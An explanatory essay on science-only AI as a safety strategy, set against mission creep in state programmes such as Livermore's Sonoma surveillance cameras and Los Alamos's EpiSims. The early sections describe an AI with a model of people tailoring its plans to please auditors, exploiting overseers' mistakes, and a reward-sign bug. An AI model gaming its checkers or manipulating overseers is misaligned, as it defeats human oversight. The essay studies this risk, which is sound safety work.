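# Mission creep from scientific AI toward security and human-facing uses in state programmes

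## Science-only AI and the case for a public sponsor

Domain-restricted AI is artificial intelligence that its developers confine to certain subjects, in this case science and engineering. The system may work on proteins, alloys or differential equations, but it should have no representation of what people think, want or do. Some AI safety researchers think such a system would be easier to make safe than a general one. It would also be harder to sell, but governments already fund a great deal of research that nobody can sell, so a government looks like the natural sponsor. The worry is mission creep, in which a programme gradually expands beyond its founders' purposes, in this case into defence, intelligence, surveillance and administrative work.

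A human model is a representation inside an AI system, explicit or learned, that predicts what people think, want or do. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from the AI company DeepMind, has almost no human model. It predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, and its developers trained it on structures measured in laboratories, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. A chatbot clearly does have a human model. Its developers first train it to continue text that people wrote, which favours any internal representation that helps to predict a writer's next word. They then adjust it using people's ratings, which teaches it what people approve of. There are many degrees between the two, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the person who set it.

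### Reasons for caution about human models

The standard statement of the case is *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. MIRI reported the essay in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Kumar and Garrabrant observed that most safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was heading toward human models. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers let the system learn them from what people say, choose or approve. They wanted more practical work on safety research that avoids human models, which they thought the field had neglected, but they did not ask their colleagues to stop their own work.

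Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that they make a system's outputs harder to audit. Suppose engineers have an AGI design a mass transit system for a new city. They run it first on data from a made-up city, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan, because the system had no way to tailor it to the engineers' judgement. If it does model people, it may have found a plan that suits the judges rather than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement of the people who check them, which makes the check less independent.

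Suppose half of all proposed plans are good and every good plan passes the audit. If bad plans pass only by accident, one time in twenty, then a plan that passes is good about 95 per cent of the time. If the system has learned what auditors like and its bad plans pass one time in two, the figure falls to 67 per cent. Leaving out human models does not fully remove the problem, because engineers who reject odd plans and debug the system until its plans look right are also slowly selecting for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search.

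Another argument is that a programming error in a system's goal does more damage if the goal is about people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of an objective with the wrong sign, which would make a puzzle-solver fail at puzzles but could be horrific in a system meant to do what people want. OpenAI's researchers saw a small real case in the same year, when a bug reversed the reward in a language model's training and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. Knowledge of people also makes manipulation easier, since a system that can predict its overseers' mistakes can exploit them. And a system that accurately encodes human values gives outsiders something to threaten.

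Two further reasons in the essay are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might also develop parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought the added risk was small.

Garrabrant later came to think that the 2019 essay had left out the best reason for restricting AI by subject. In a public debate in February 2021, he argued that overseers might one day learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He had little hope that they could tell whether a system was modelling people to help them or to deceive them. Overseers would therefore have some chance of detecting violations of a rule against all thinking about people. This argument is stronger than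 any in the essay, but it depends on tools for inspecting a model's internals that would have to work on systems more capable than their inspectors.

### The reply: feasible, but not strategically

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if it can prove theorems or build materials atom by atom, someone still has to turn that ability into a better future, and has to specify each task without help from a machine that understands what people mean. They also conceded that some tasks, such as transit, involve people from the start, and that a system that imitates human thinking may perform better.

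Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), pressed these points much harder in a comment under the essay. The notice for the 2021 debate, *scott and rohin doublecrux on ai with human models*, names him as the critic but misspells his surname. Shah argued that a system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that each bit of information about what its makers want halves the number that remain, so twenty bits pick out one behaviour from about a million. The most useful systems, he argued, will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that much information about what people want understands people well, so it has a human model, perhaps one that nobody meant to put there. Developers who withhold the information limit what the system can do.

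From this Shah concluded that AI without human models is probably feasible technically but not strategically. The plan works only if nobody builds the most useful systems before someone has solved the problems that human models bring. He allowed that very strong global coordination could ensure this, as could a single developer whose system was so far ahead of all others that its owner could decide what anyone built next. But he found it hard to believe that a system unable to predict how society would react could give its owner that much control.

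The reply is weaker for some subjects than for others. A protein model needs little information about what people want, because experiments can score its answers. Shah made a similar point in 2021, citing AlphaFold as proof that a machine can do better-than-human science without modelling humans. He would still have bet against a system that reasons well about science in general without learning to reason from people, since learning from people is so much easier. Even Shah thought it worthwhile to push AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he doubted that anyone in a competitive field would keep to such a restriction.

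### What pulls companies toward people

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, discusses "STEM AI", a system confined to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He judges each proposal partly on what he calls performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system would fill "the economic niches that people want AGI to fill". Because STEM AI is narrow, it would be uncompetitive if general systems turn out to be practical and the economy comes to need them.

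Most of those niches involve people. Companies sell AI to customers who want it to answer letters, teach children, handle complaints or talk, and a system has to anticipate people to do these things well. Shah had some experimental evidence for this from his work with Micah Carroll. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen and must keep out of each other's way, to test whether AI agents that had practised only with copies of themselves could cooperate with human players. CHAI reported in *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019) that modelling the humans proved important and that even a naive model brought a significant improvement. A firm that makes assistants therefore has a technical as well as a commercial reason to want human models.

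OpenAI's science division shows how the pull can work inside a company. Kevin Weil took charge of OpenAI for Science by September 2025 and planned to recruit leading academics and apply GPT-5 to physics, biology and chemistry. In January 2026 his team launched Prism, a web application for researchers. According to Mint's *OpenAI lost 3 executives in one day as science division shuts down* (2026), Weil left on 17 April, the company spread the division's work across other research teams, and Prism's team of about ten moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding application. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* describes the company as shifting its focus to coding and enterprise customers to regain ground from Anthropic.

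The episode shows a pull toward general products with paying customers, not a clean shift from science to conversation. Mint notes that OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for the life sciences, at the same time, and code is not a human-facing subject in the way that persuasion or casework is. The same thing happened in robotics that November. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company broke up its specialist team and moved the researchers elsewhere as its general-purpose models began to run robots. The result for domain restriction is much the same either way, because a general model that has learned from human writing contains models of humans whether its buyer wants a conversation or a chemical synthesis.

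General training is not an obvious handicap in science either. Mint reports that OpenAI's older GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent. Both are general language models. Answering exam questions is not the same as doing research, but scores like these give a company little reason to pay for a separate model with no knowledge of people.

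### The case for a public sponsor

A government can fund science-only AI even if it is not the most useful system on the market, which directly addresses Shah's objection. A publicly funded laboratory can accept a lower ceiling on performance in exchange for safety, as long as the science is worth having. Much of that science, such as a new catalyst or a map of protein structures, spreads its benefits so thinly across so many people that no single firm could charge for it. Not depending on sales also helps with audits. While a product that has to please users is under constant selection for looking good, a public laboratory can score its system on whether the crystal formed or the reactor model matched the reactor.

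The law can also set limits on a public programme. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers should decide early whether a system will model humans at all, because human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. A founding statute is a good place to record that decision. The legislature can list the programme's purposes, forbid others, and tie the money to the list. A manager who then lends the system to the police is breaking the law, whereas a company manager who did the same would only be departing from a policy that the board could quickly rewrite.

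People outside a state programme are also supposed to oversee it. Legislators can summon its director, auditors can follow its spending, and each budget renewal gives both a chance to ask what the AI systems have been doing. Opposition politicians have a motive to find out. Sponsors who want to change the programme's purpose openly have to win a vote, and opponents will know that the vote is taking place. A company's shareholders have no comparable oversight, and the general public, which bears the risk, has no say in the company's decisions.

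Governments can also impose binding limits on competing projects, which no company can do. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, a "CERN for AI" named after the European particle physics laboratory, which would gather leading scientists from all the signatory countries while limits on computing power restrained the most dangerous projects elsewhere. This would be one form of the global coordination that Shah thought could make the plan work. However, the consortium's mission would be safety research, not science in general, and it would have a security function from the start because its duties would include an emergency system through which world leaders could halt AI development.

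The United States would not need to create a new institution for science-only AI, because it already has the 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy. These laboratories have the scientists, the computers and decades of public funding. But some of them also design nuclear weapons, and the department's interests as their sponsor have never been only scientific.

### The argument against relying on the sponsor

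All of this makes the government the guardian that everyone else relies on to keep the restriction in force. The following argument against trusting it with that job is a reconstruction from several separate debates and belongs to no single author.

1. Many of the security and administrative uses that states want from AI need human models.
2. Public science programmes tend to take on such uses.
3. The limit is the sponsor's own to lift, and sponsors lift it when priorities change.

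Therefore public sponsorship alone is not a reliable guardian of domain restriction.

Each premise can fail for a different reason. A science programme can gain a military purpose by taking on warhead simulation and still not model people, so a record of defence work does not settle the matter. The new uses have to involve people, such as reading intercepted messages or predicting which claimants are lying. The claim about a tendency needs more than a handful of well-known cases, because a programme that kept to its subject for forty years is unlikely to be written about much. Since a legislature can nearly always repeal a law it has passed, the claim about lifting the limit needs evidence of how often legislatures do so, how quickly, and against how much resistance.

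The argument does not depend on mission creep happening in every programme, though. A laboratory that has built a powerful scientific model already has the computers and staff to train another on human text, and a single decision to do so would end the restriction. But the conclusion is only about public sponsorship alone. Sponsorship might still work when combined with a safeguard the sponsor cannot easily undo, and it might still be better than leaving the job to companies.

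## What counts as mission creep

"Mission creep" is a programme's gradual growth beyond its founders' purposes. The term comes from war reporting. According to The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control*, it first appeared in the English-language press on 12 February 1993, in a story the journalist Christopher Burns filed from Somalia. An American-led force had gone there to halt clan warfare and deliver aid. By February it was also rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces, and Burns described this wider role as unofficial.

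A programme can grow without mission creep. When the United States was bombing Islamic State in Iraq in 2014, the Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said mission creep has nothing to do with numbers of troops or sorties, or with timelines: "It's about the mission itself." The Pentagon defines a mission as a task together with its purpose, so a mission can change while the task stays the same. A laboratory that doubles its computers to study more proteins still has the same mission. But if a weather office that forecasts wind for farmers starts forecasting it for bomber crews, its mission has changed, even though its staff may do the same work.

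The analyst Adam Siegel divided mission creep into four types in 1998. Suppose a public laboratory models nuclear reactors for power stations. If it has to start taking its own measurements to get the model right, that is task accretion, because the new task serves the original objective. If it also agrees to check a submarine reactor for the navy, that is a mission shift. If most of its work is for the navy ten years later and nobody can say when that became the objective, the laboratory has undergone a mission transition. A mission leap is a change made by explicit decision, such as a minister announcing that the laboratory now works for the navy.

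People usually use "creep" to mean shifts and transitions. A leap is better called redirection, an open decision by a sponsor to give an existing programme a different purpose. In the argument against public sponsorship, creep is evidence for the premise that science programmes tend to take on new uses, while redirection is evidence for the premise that sponsors lift limits when their priorities change.

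It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a mission crept or people in authority approved the changes. In *Mission Creep* (1996), a monograph for the US Army's staff college, Major Michael Beech studied how the relief operation in Somalia turned into a hunt for a clan leader. Eighteen American soldiers died in a raid on 3 October 1993, and President Clinton later told the parents of three of them that the news had dumbfounded him. But Clinton had ordered the special forces there, his administration had strongly supported the United Nations resolution calling for the clan leader's capture, and the press had covered several earlier raids. Someone who knew only how the operation began and ended would call it creep, but Beech found that people in authority had approved much of it, under policies that contradicted each other.

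People also use the term to attack policies they oppose. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke recalled that in the Clinton administration nobody defined it and people invoked it "only to kill someone else's proposal". When American troops entered Haiti in 1994, the administration said they would stay out of everyday policing, but officials announced a change barely a day later. In the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994), critics say the police role exceeded the operation's original scope, while the Pentagon calls it essential to success.

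Some definitions assume that mission creep is bad. Beech counts only added tasks that directly conflict with the intended outcome. Siegel, in the US military journal JFQ (2000), mentions a definition in which forces move from achievable missions to impossible ones, and objects that it assumes failure. Neither definition suits domain restriction, because a science programme could take up surveillance and do it very well.

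### Koops's definition of function creep

Function creep is the same kind of growth in a technology or data system. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops complained that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

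A system's proper activity is what it ought to do, which is narrower than what someone could do with it. An entry on *function creep* in a set of notes on digital ethics gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though someone could crush a skull with it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines an AI system's function as predicting, recognising or generating X using Y. AlphaFold predicts the positions of atoms (X) using an amino acid sequence (Y). If a later system used a patient's medical record to predict whether she would keep an appointment, both X and Y would be different, and comparing the two descriptions would show the change. The definition misses changes of purpose, because a wind forecast has the same X and Y whether farmers or bomber crews read it.

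A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing a system does, not just how much of it the system does. The notes on digital ethics cite a 2009 study of forensic DNA databases by Dahl and Sætnan, whose title begins "It all happened so slowly". Authorities in Britain and Norway widened the purposes of these databases in the name of security. The wider uses challenged the presumption of innocence and confronted citizens with family ties they had not known about. This change was transformative, even if each step was small, because the databases were no longer just lists of offenders.

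Koops uses "imperceptibly" to mean that a series of small steps, such as adding a little more data or one more group of users, can look like more of the same even after they have changed what kind of system it is. The change need not be secret. "Therewith contestable" follows from the other two conditions. People would normally argue about a change of kind, but if they haven't noticed it, they haven't had that argument. The change therefore remains open to challenge, even if its supporters would have won.

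Koops also asks why authors call some expansions function creep and others innovation, since both give an existing system new uses. Koops answers that creep causes concern partly because those involved have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative and therefore needs discussion. A company that adds a camera to a telephone advertises the change, but if a city's traffic cameras start reading number plates for the tax office, residents may not learn of it until they receive a demand for payment.

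Under this definition, an open debate can turn creep into innovation even if the system stays the same. That makes sense in privacy law, where it matters a great deal whether someone has justified a use to the people it affects, but it is less reassuring to a safety researcher. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system with a human model can tailor its outputs to the people who check them, and it can do that whether or not a parliament has debated its use. Creep in a science programme is therefore mostly evidence about how well the sponsor is guarding the restriction, and whether the system has become more dangerous has to be assessed separately.

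### If repurposing is normal

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is not an exception, because designers build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can repurpose them. An employer might install a system to control who enters the premises, then use it to record attendance, and later to check whether workers are wearing face masks. In his view, calling each new use "creep" treats the ordinary working of the technology as a malfunction and implies that its owners otherwise have it under control. It also takes the original purpose for granted, although someone chose that purpose, possibly without considering the people whose data the system holds.

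Kornweitz's main example involves no technical change. The World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, keeps biometric data on food aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. It announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to the intelligence services, to improve its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. Under Koops's definition, this is not mission creep, because the database did nothing new. Kornweitz replies that the mere possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk.

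Kornweitz is also sceptical of the usual remedies. Koops recommends regular assessments, at which those responsible for a system either argue that a change fits its purpose or take steps to make the change more acceptable. Fantin and Vogiatzoglou, two legal scholars, would design police software to pause when a use looks incompatible with the software's purpose and wait for a person to clear it. Kornweitz points out that the pause can harm people, such as someone who can't get her documents from an office until the system finishes. In his view, function creep is possible because people believe that design can control use.

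If Kornweitz is right, nearly every public programme will acquire a new use, so an investigator learns very little from finding one. It would be more informative to ask which uses arrived, how soon, and whether they involved people. A rule that permits only listed uses would also need constant enforcement, because the technology normally spreads to new ones. Making the unwanted use technically difficult would probably work better, though Kornweitz would presumably doubt that as well.

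But his examples do not support a claim about "any algorithmic system". Face recognition, food aid records and a hospital algorithm he discusses elsewhere in the essay all process data about people, which many organisations want. A protein model is much harder to repurpose, because it returns nothing of interest when given intercepted letters. The objection is strong for general models trained on human writing but weak for narrow scientific ones. With a narrow model, the computers it runs on and the people who built it are most likely to be put to new uses.

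### Organisation, infrastructure and model

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, describes an AI system as something that takes in inputs, abstracts them into models, and uses those models to produce an outcome. The model is therefore one part of a system. Infrastructure, meaning computers, data and staff, supports the system, and an organisation with a charter and a budget runs all of it. Any of these can drift from its original purpose while the others do not.

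An organisation drifts when it acquires new customers or duties. In their essay collection *Mission Creep* (Beech's monograph has the same title), Adams and Murray apply the term to the whole US Department of Defense and ask whether it has taken over too much of the country's foreign policy. The government drew on the department's enormous resources to deal with terrorism and insurgencies after the Cold War, and did so faster after the attacks of September 2001. Spare capacity also attracts new work in science, where a supercomputer bought for climate research can run almost any other program. Koops relates function creep to what Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation in 1977, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have.

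A laboratory can take on warhead simulation without acquiring human models, because the model changes only when someone retrains it or connects it to something new. A model can also change while its purpose stays the same, which is easier to overlook. Markus Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes a pattern in surveillance law in which the purpose of a power stays much the same while its safeguards gradually weaken. Legislators grant the power with strict limits, and someone later argues that the limits make it ineffective.

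A domain restriction is a safeguard of this kind. A programme to discover new materials, for example, might be barred from training its models on human writing. Its researchers might ask for an exception so that the model can read published papers, and then for another so that it can learn from conversations with its users, who describe what they want vaguely. If both are granted, the programme's mission has not crept, because it is still discovering materials, but its AI now has a model of humans.

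### Dual use, dual missions and spin-offs

An item can be dual use without any change in what people intend to do with it. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". Much of science fits that definition. A better alloy, for example, is dual use as soon as a laboratory makes it, even if no military ever uses it. Showing that a programme's results have military value therefore does not show mission creep.

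A programme has a declared dual mission if its founding document names both scientific and security purposes, as the order behind the US government's Genesis Mission does. Defence work in such a programme is not mission creep, and it is weak evidence that science programmes drift, though critics may still object to combining the two purposes. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is closer to a case of redirection, because ministers openly pressed an existing body to concentrate on defence.

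Military research also spreads in the other direction, into civilian life. The internet descends from a network that the Pentagon's research agency funded, and drivers navigate by satellites that the US military launched. People usually call these spin-offs and count them as innovation. Some spin-offs involve people far more than the original did, as internet advertising does, so civilian use does not rule out models of people. But a spin-off from a weapons laboratory is not evidence of whether a science laboratory keeps to science.

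### A four-question test

These distinctions reduce to four questions about any change in a programme.

1. What did the founding document say?
2. Who decided the change?
3. Was it visible to people who could have stopped it?
4. Did the new use need human models?

The founding document is the baseline for judging mission creep, and a vague one is little help. The Week makes this point about the 2014 airstrikes in Iraq, whose supposedly limited aims were humanitarian help and the protection of American personnel. With more than 10,000 US government employees and contractors in the country, protecting them could justify many new kinds of combat. A science programme whose charter mentions "the national interest" has the same problem, because almost nothing it does later could count as creep. The second and third questions distinguish creep from redirection. The fourth is about the restriction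 itself and needs an answer even when the mission has not changed.

Suppose a national climate centre was founded by law to understand and predict the climate. If the air force uses the centre's public forecasts to plan a landing, that is dual use, and the centre has changed nothing. If the director signs a yearly contract with military planners to forecast wind and waves for one stretch of coast, and lists the income under "external services", that is mission creep. An official has taken on a military purpose that the legislature had not approved and was unlikely to notice. The domain restriction is still intact, because the centre's model still predicts weather from measurements. The centre would breach that restriction if it also forecast where villagers will go when the river floods, because it would then have to predict what people will decide.

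An epidemic model comes closer to needing a human model. The simplest kind divides a population of N into S people who can catch the disease, I people who have it and the rest, who have recovered. It predicts βSI/N new infections a day, where β combines how often people meet with how easily they infect each other. If β is 0.3 and a city of a million has 900,000 susceptible people and 1,000 infected ones, the model predicts 270 new cases a day. The number β is a very limited human model, because it depends on how people behave on average but doesn't describe any individual. Now suppose that the health ministry adds telephone records and uses the system to predict which people will break quarantine. The prediction has changed from a number of cases to the movements of a named person, and the new use clearly needs a human model.

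This is mission creep if officials did it by extending an old data-sharing agreement, but it is redirection, and perhaps defensible, if parliament passed an emergency law after a debate. The answer to the fourth question is the same either way.

Cases involving shared infrastructure are harder to classify. Suppose a benefits agency borrows a chemistry laboratory's computers at night to train a system that predicts which claimants are lying. The laboratory's founding document does not mention its computers, two middle managers made the arrangement, and hardly anyone outside knows of it. The new system needs models of people, but the chemistry model has not changed. The arrangement breaches a restriction on the whole programme but not one on the chemistry model alone, so whoever writes the restriction has to specify which it covers.

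### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion is the limiting case, because the sponsor rejects the boundary between civilian and military work. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017. The policy aims to have the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, people and facilities, with results moving in both directions. The 2017 national AI plan applies the same aim to AI.

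Asking the first three questions reveals little under a fusion policy. A university laboratory might move from recognising tumours in scans to recognising vehicles in satellite images. Its charter may mention only medicine, but the state, as its sponsor, has already publicly decided that civilian research should serve the armed forces where it can. Fusion differs from a declared dual mission, which covers one programme and leaves others civilian, because it removes the presumption that any programme is civilian only.

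However, a policy does not show what every laboratory does. Chinese leaders promoted fusion partly because the defence industry and the civilian economy were so separate, and secrecy rules and purchasing habits that favour the established state arms companies have kept many private firms out of defence work. Military work also does not always involve people, as the satellite images show. An investigator would still have to examine a particular Chinese science programme's data and systems to find out whether it has acquired human models, since its official purposes would not settle the matter.

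## Which state uses of AI need models of people

The argument against public sponsorship begins with the premise that many of the security and administrative uses states want from AI need models of people. A program that predicts which employee will leak secrets clearly has to represent employees, but one that predicts how the metal in a warhead ages clearly doesn't. Most uses fall between these two, and the table below orders them by how closely a system has to represent people.

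| What the system represents | Examples of state uses | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No people | Warhead ageing, nuclear forensics | How materials behave |
| Traces that people leave | Satellite monitoring, cyber defence | How vehicles move or computers exchange data |
| Populations | Epidemics, evacuations | How large groups behave |
| Individuals | Benefit fraud, insider threats, suicide risk | What a particular person will do |
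| Conversation and text | Analysts' assistants, permit review | What a person would write and a reader would accept |

Engineers at the US national laboratories have built systems at every level of this scale. In some projects the representation of people became more detailed over time, usually because the added detail made the system work better.

### Security work without people

Much of the most secret security work is physics. The plutonium in a nuclear warhead slowly damages itself as it decays, so weapons scientists simulate how its properties change and compare the results with measurements. Nuclear forensics, the tracing of smuggled nuclear material to its source, also relies on physics and chemistry. For example, investigators can estimate when a batch of plutonium was last purified. Purification removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life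 of 14.3 years. After t years the batch has 2^(t/14.3) − 1 atoms of americium for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, if one ignores the americium's own much slower decay. A ratio of one to four therefore means the batch was purified about 4.6 years earlier. An AI system could learn to make such estimates from isotope measurements without any information about the smugglers.

Some machine vision also needs no model of people. *From Video to Knowledge*, a 2011 article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, mentions methods for finding areas of interest in simulations of nuclear weapons physics. It also mentions software that searches for microscopic flaws in the glass optics of a giant laser.

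A defender of public sponsorship can therefore point out that a state could get a great deal of security from AI that has no human models. A weapons laboratory might then find a domain restriction easier to work under than a benefits office would. But states also want to know where people are going, what they are planning and whether they are telling the truth. The Livermore article is mainly about software for watching people and vehicles from the air, and mentions weapons simulations only in passing.

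### Sonoma and the cameras that followed

That software grew out of Sonoma, a Department of Energy project to build wide-area cameras that could help detect the spread of nuclear weapons. *Wide-Area Motion Imagery Systems*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the idea to satellites that would track movements at suspected weapons sites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, did not take up the idea, and Livermore's engineers flew the cameras on aircraft. Because Sonoma had a security purpose from the start, it is poor evidence that science programmes drift toward security, but it is better evidence of how a system that represents only moving objects can lead to one that represents behaviour.

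*Sonoma Persistent Surveillance System* (Pennington 2006), written by the physicist who led the project, describes how the system tracks movement across a city. An aircraft circles the city with six 11-megapixel cameras in a mount that stays locked on one point on the ground. Twice a second, onboard computers match the picture to map coordinates and redraw it as if the cameras were directly overhead. They then remove everything that has not moved, leaving only moving dots. The aircraft sends each dot's position to the ground, with an occasional full picture to serve as the map. An analyst can then follow a dot from one building to another and see where else it stops.

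The team tested the system in four flight experiments while drivers and pedestrians acted out scenarios on the ground. Pennington reports that it could track up to 8,000 moving objects over an area the size of a small city, and individual people over smaller areas. These are the laboratory's own figures from an entry for an industry award, so they probably show the system at its best.

Sonoma did not need a model of people for this. It represented a car as a patch of pixels with a position and a speed, and the analyst had to work out who was driving and why. The use was still human-facing because it was surveillance of people. A programme could therefore carry out surveillance even if it were banned from using models of people. Banning surveillance would also not stop a programme from using such models for other purposes.

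Pennington's entry already proposed other customers, including border guards, harbour authorities and city police, but the military moved faster. Mark Duchaineau, a Livermore computer scientist, recalled that defence officials realised "they could use the same techniques to look for terrorist activities". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that the Department of Defense took over the camera work in 2005 and built two systems from it, Constant Hawk for the Army and Angel Fire for the Marines and the Air Force. According to RUSI, the Army sent Constant Hawk to Iraq in 2006 to help against roadside bombs. Defense Media Network says the first version stored its pictures on the aircraft until it landed. Analysts could therefore use it to trace people after they had planted a bomb, but hardly to stop them beforehand.

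The cameras improved much faster than people's ability to watch the footage. Livermore's first Sonoma sensor had 4 million pixels in 2003. ARGUS-IS, a later military system that combined 368 mobile-phone cameras, had 1.8 billion pixels and could cover 100 square kilometres. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, cites an estimate that US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded 24 years' worth of video in 2009, more than their operators could analyse.

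Persistics, the Livermore software described in the 2011 article, compressed video about 1,000-fold in tests on Constant Hawk pictures, tracked people and vehicles for hours, and searched for anomalies. The laboratory's scientists were also developing ways to detect behaviour that departed from "normal social and cultural patterns". Software can only flag such a departure if it has some representation of what people normally do in that place, which is a shallow model of people. Livermore reported a measured result for the compression but gave no figure for how often suspicious behaviour turned out to be hostile.

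Cyber defence can change in the same way. A program can look for a known malicious file without any information about people, but it needs a record of an employee's habits to flag her for logging in at three in the morning. In both fields, engineers add models of people because there is too much data for analysts to judge themselves.

### A synthetic city at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, began modelling whole populations to study traffic. Its Transportation Analysis and Simulation System (TRANSIMS) received money from the Department of Transportation. EpiSims's developers recalled in Scientific American that TRANSIMS started as a way to study the effects of building or rerouting roads. The original model represented Portland, Oregon.

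*Proximity Networks and Epidemics* explains how the simulation worked. The modellers first created a synthetic population whose ages, incomes and other characteristics matched the census in combination. No synthetic resident corresponded to a real one, but the city had the right number of, say, young families on low incomes. The modellers then gave each synthetic household the schedule of a similar real one, taken from surveys in which several thousand households had recorded their daily activities. For example, a synthetic retired couple might go shopping at ten because a surveyed retired couple did.

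TRANSIMS planned a journey for every resident and simulated all the journeys together, so that drivers got in each other's way. It divided the roads into 7.5-metre stretches and the day into one-second steps. *Scaling laws for the movement of people between locations* reports that the simulated traffic compared well with observed traffic. TRANSIMS could also estimate the vehicles' emissions.

A simulation of where 1.6 million people spend their day is also useful for studying disease. In 2000, Los Alamos researchers began building an epidemic model, EpiSims, on top of TRANSIMS. EpiSims calculated from the schedules who was in the same building as whom, and for how long, instead of using the single number β in the simple epidemic formula. For Portland, this gave a network with more than 6 million links between 1.6 million people and about 181,000 locations.

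With funding from a Department of Homeland Security programme, the team used this network to simulate a smallpox attack. In the simulation, attackers released the virus in busy indoor places and infected about 1,000 people, and the authorities noticed on the tenth day. The team compared four responses:

- doing nothing
- vaccinating the whole city within four days
- tracing and vaccinating the contacts of infected people and quarantining the sick
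- the same targeted response with half the staff.

They also delayed the response by four, seven or ten days, and varied whether infected people began staying at home before they became infectious, about a day afterwards, or not at all. How soon infected people stayed at home had by far the largest effect on the number of deaths, followed by the delay in the response. The choice of response mattered much less, so targeted vaccination looked feasible if the authorities detected the attack quickly.

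There was no real attack to compare this with. The team also had to assume the most important factor, when people would stay at home, because EpiSims did not predict it. Anyone who wanted a more reliable answer therefore had a reason to model people's decisions as well as their timetables.

EpiSims soon had both security and medical uses. A project page, *Epidemiological Simulation Systems (EpiSims)*, describes a tool for informing decision makers about the consequences of a biological attack and the resulting demand for health services. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2004) announced a health research grant for a team under Stephen Eubank to build an artificial city of 1.5 million people and study how human contact spreads disease. TRANSIMS, a road-planning tool, had become the basis of bioterrorism planning within a few years, but it already included a model of people because it needed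 one to predict traffic jams.

Later work at this scale has included people's decisions. EpiCast, another Los Alamos simulator, models the United States with more than 322 million synthetic people. In its basic version, the modellers fix in advance how these people respond to an outbreak. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* adds fear, which spreads through the population alongside the disease. An evacuation model would also need to include people's decisions, because the traffic on each road out of a city depends on who leaves and when.

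These models are still very different from the ones that worry Kumar and Garrabrant. A synthetic resident of Portland follows a schedule that an engineer can read, and the simulation has no information about the people who will check its results. But a rule against all human models would ban this simulation and most serious work on epidemics.

### Suicide risk among veterans

Predicting what one real person will do requires that person's records. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces, has electronic records on more than 25 million people. The Department of Energy has some of the world's fastest computers. In 2016, the two departments agreed to combine these records and computers. *A landmark federal interagency collaboration to promote data science in health care* (Justice, McMahon and colleagues, 2024) puts the partnership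 at $79.6 million. Its original purpose was medical research, and its first three clinical projects covered suicide, prostate cancer and heart disease. One obstacle, according to Justice and colleagues, is that the Energy Department cannot currently spend its own appropriated funds on health research.

The suicide project needed information that the VA did not record in a structured form. Losing a home or a job can sharply raise a person's risk of suicide, but a doctor may mention it only in a written note. Researchers used language-processing software to find nine kinds of life event in these notes, including unstable housing, trouble with the law, isolation and access to lethal means. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2019) described its own similar work, which used deep learning to analyse veterans' health records.

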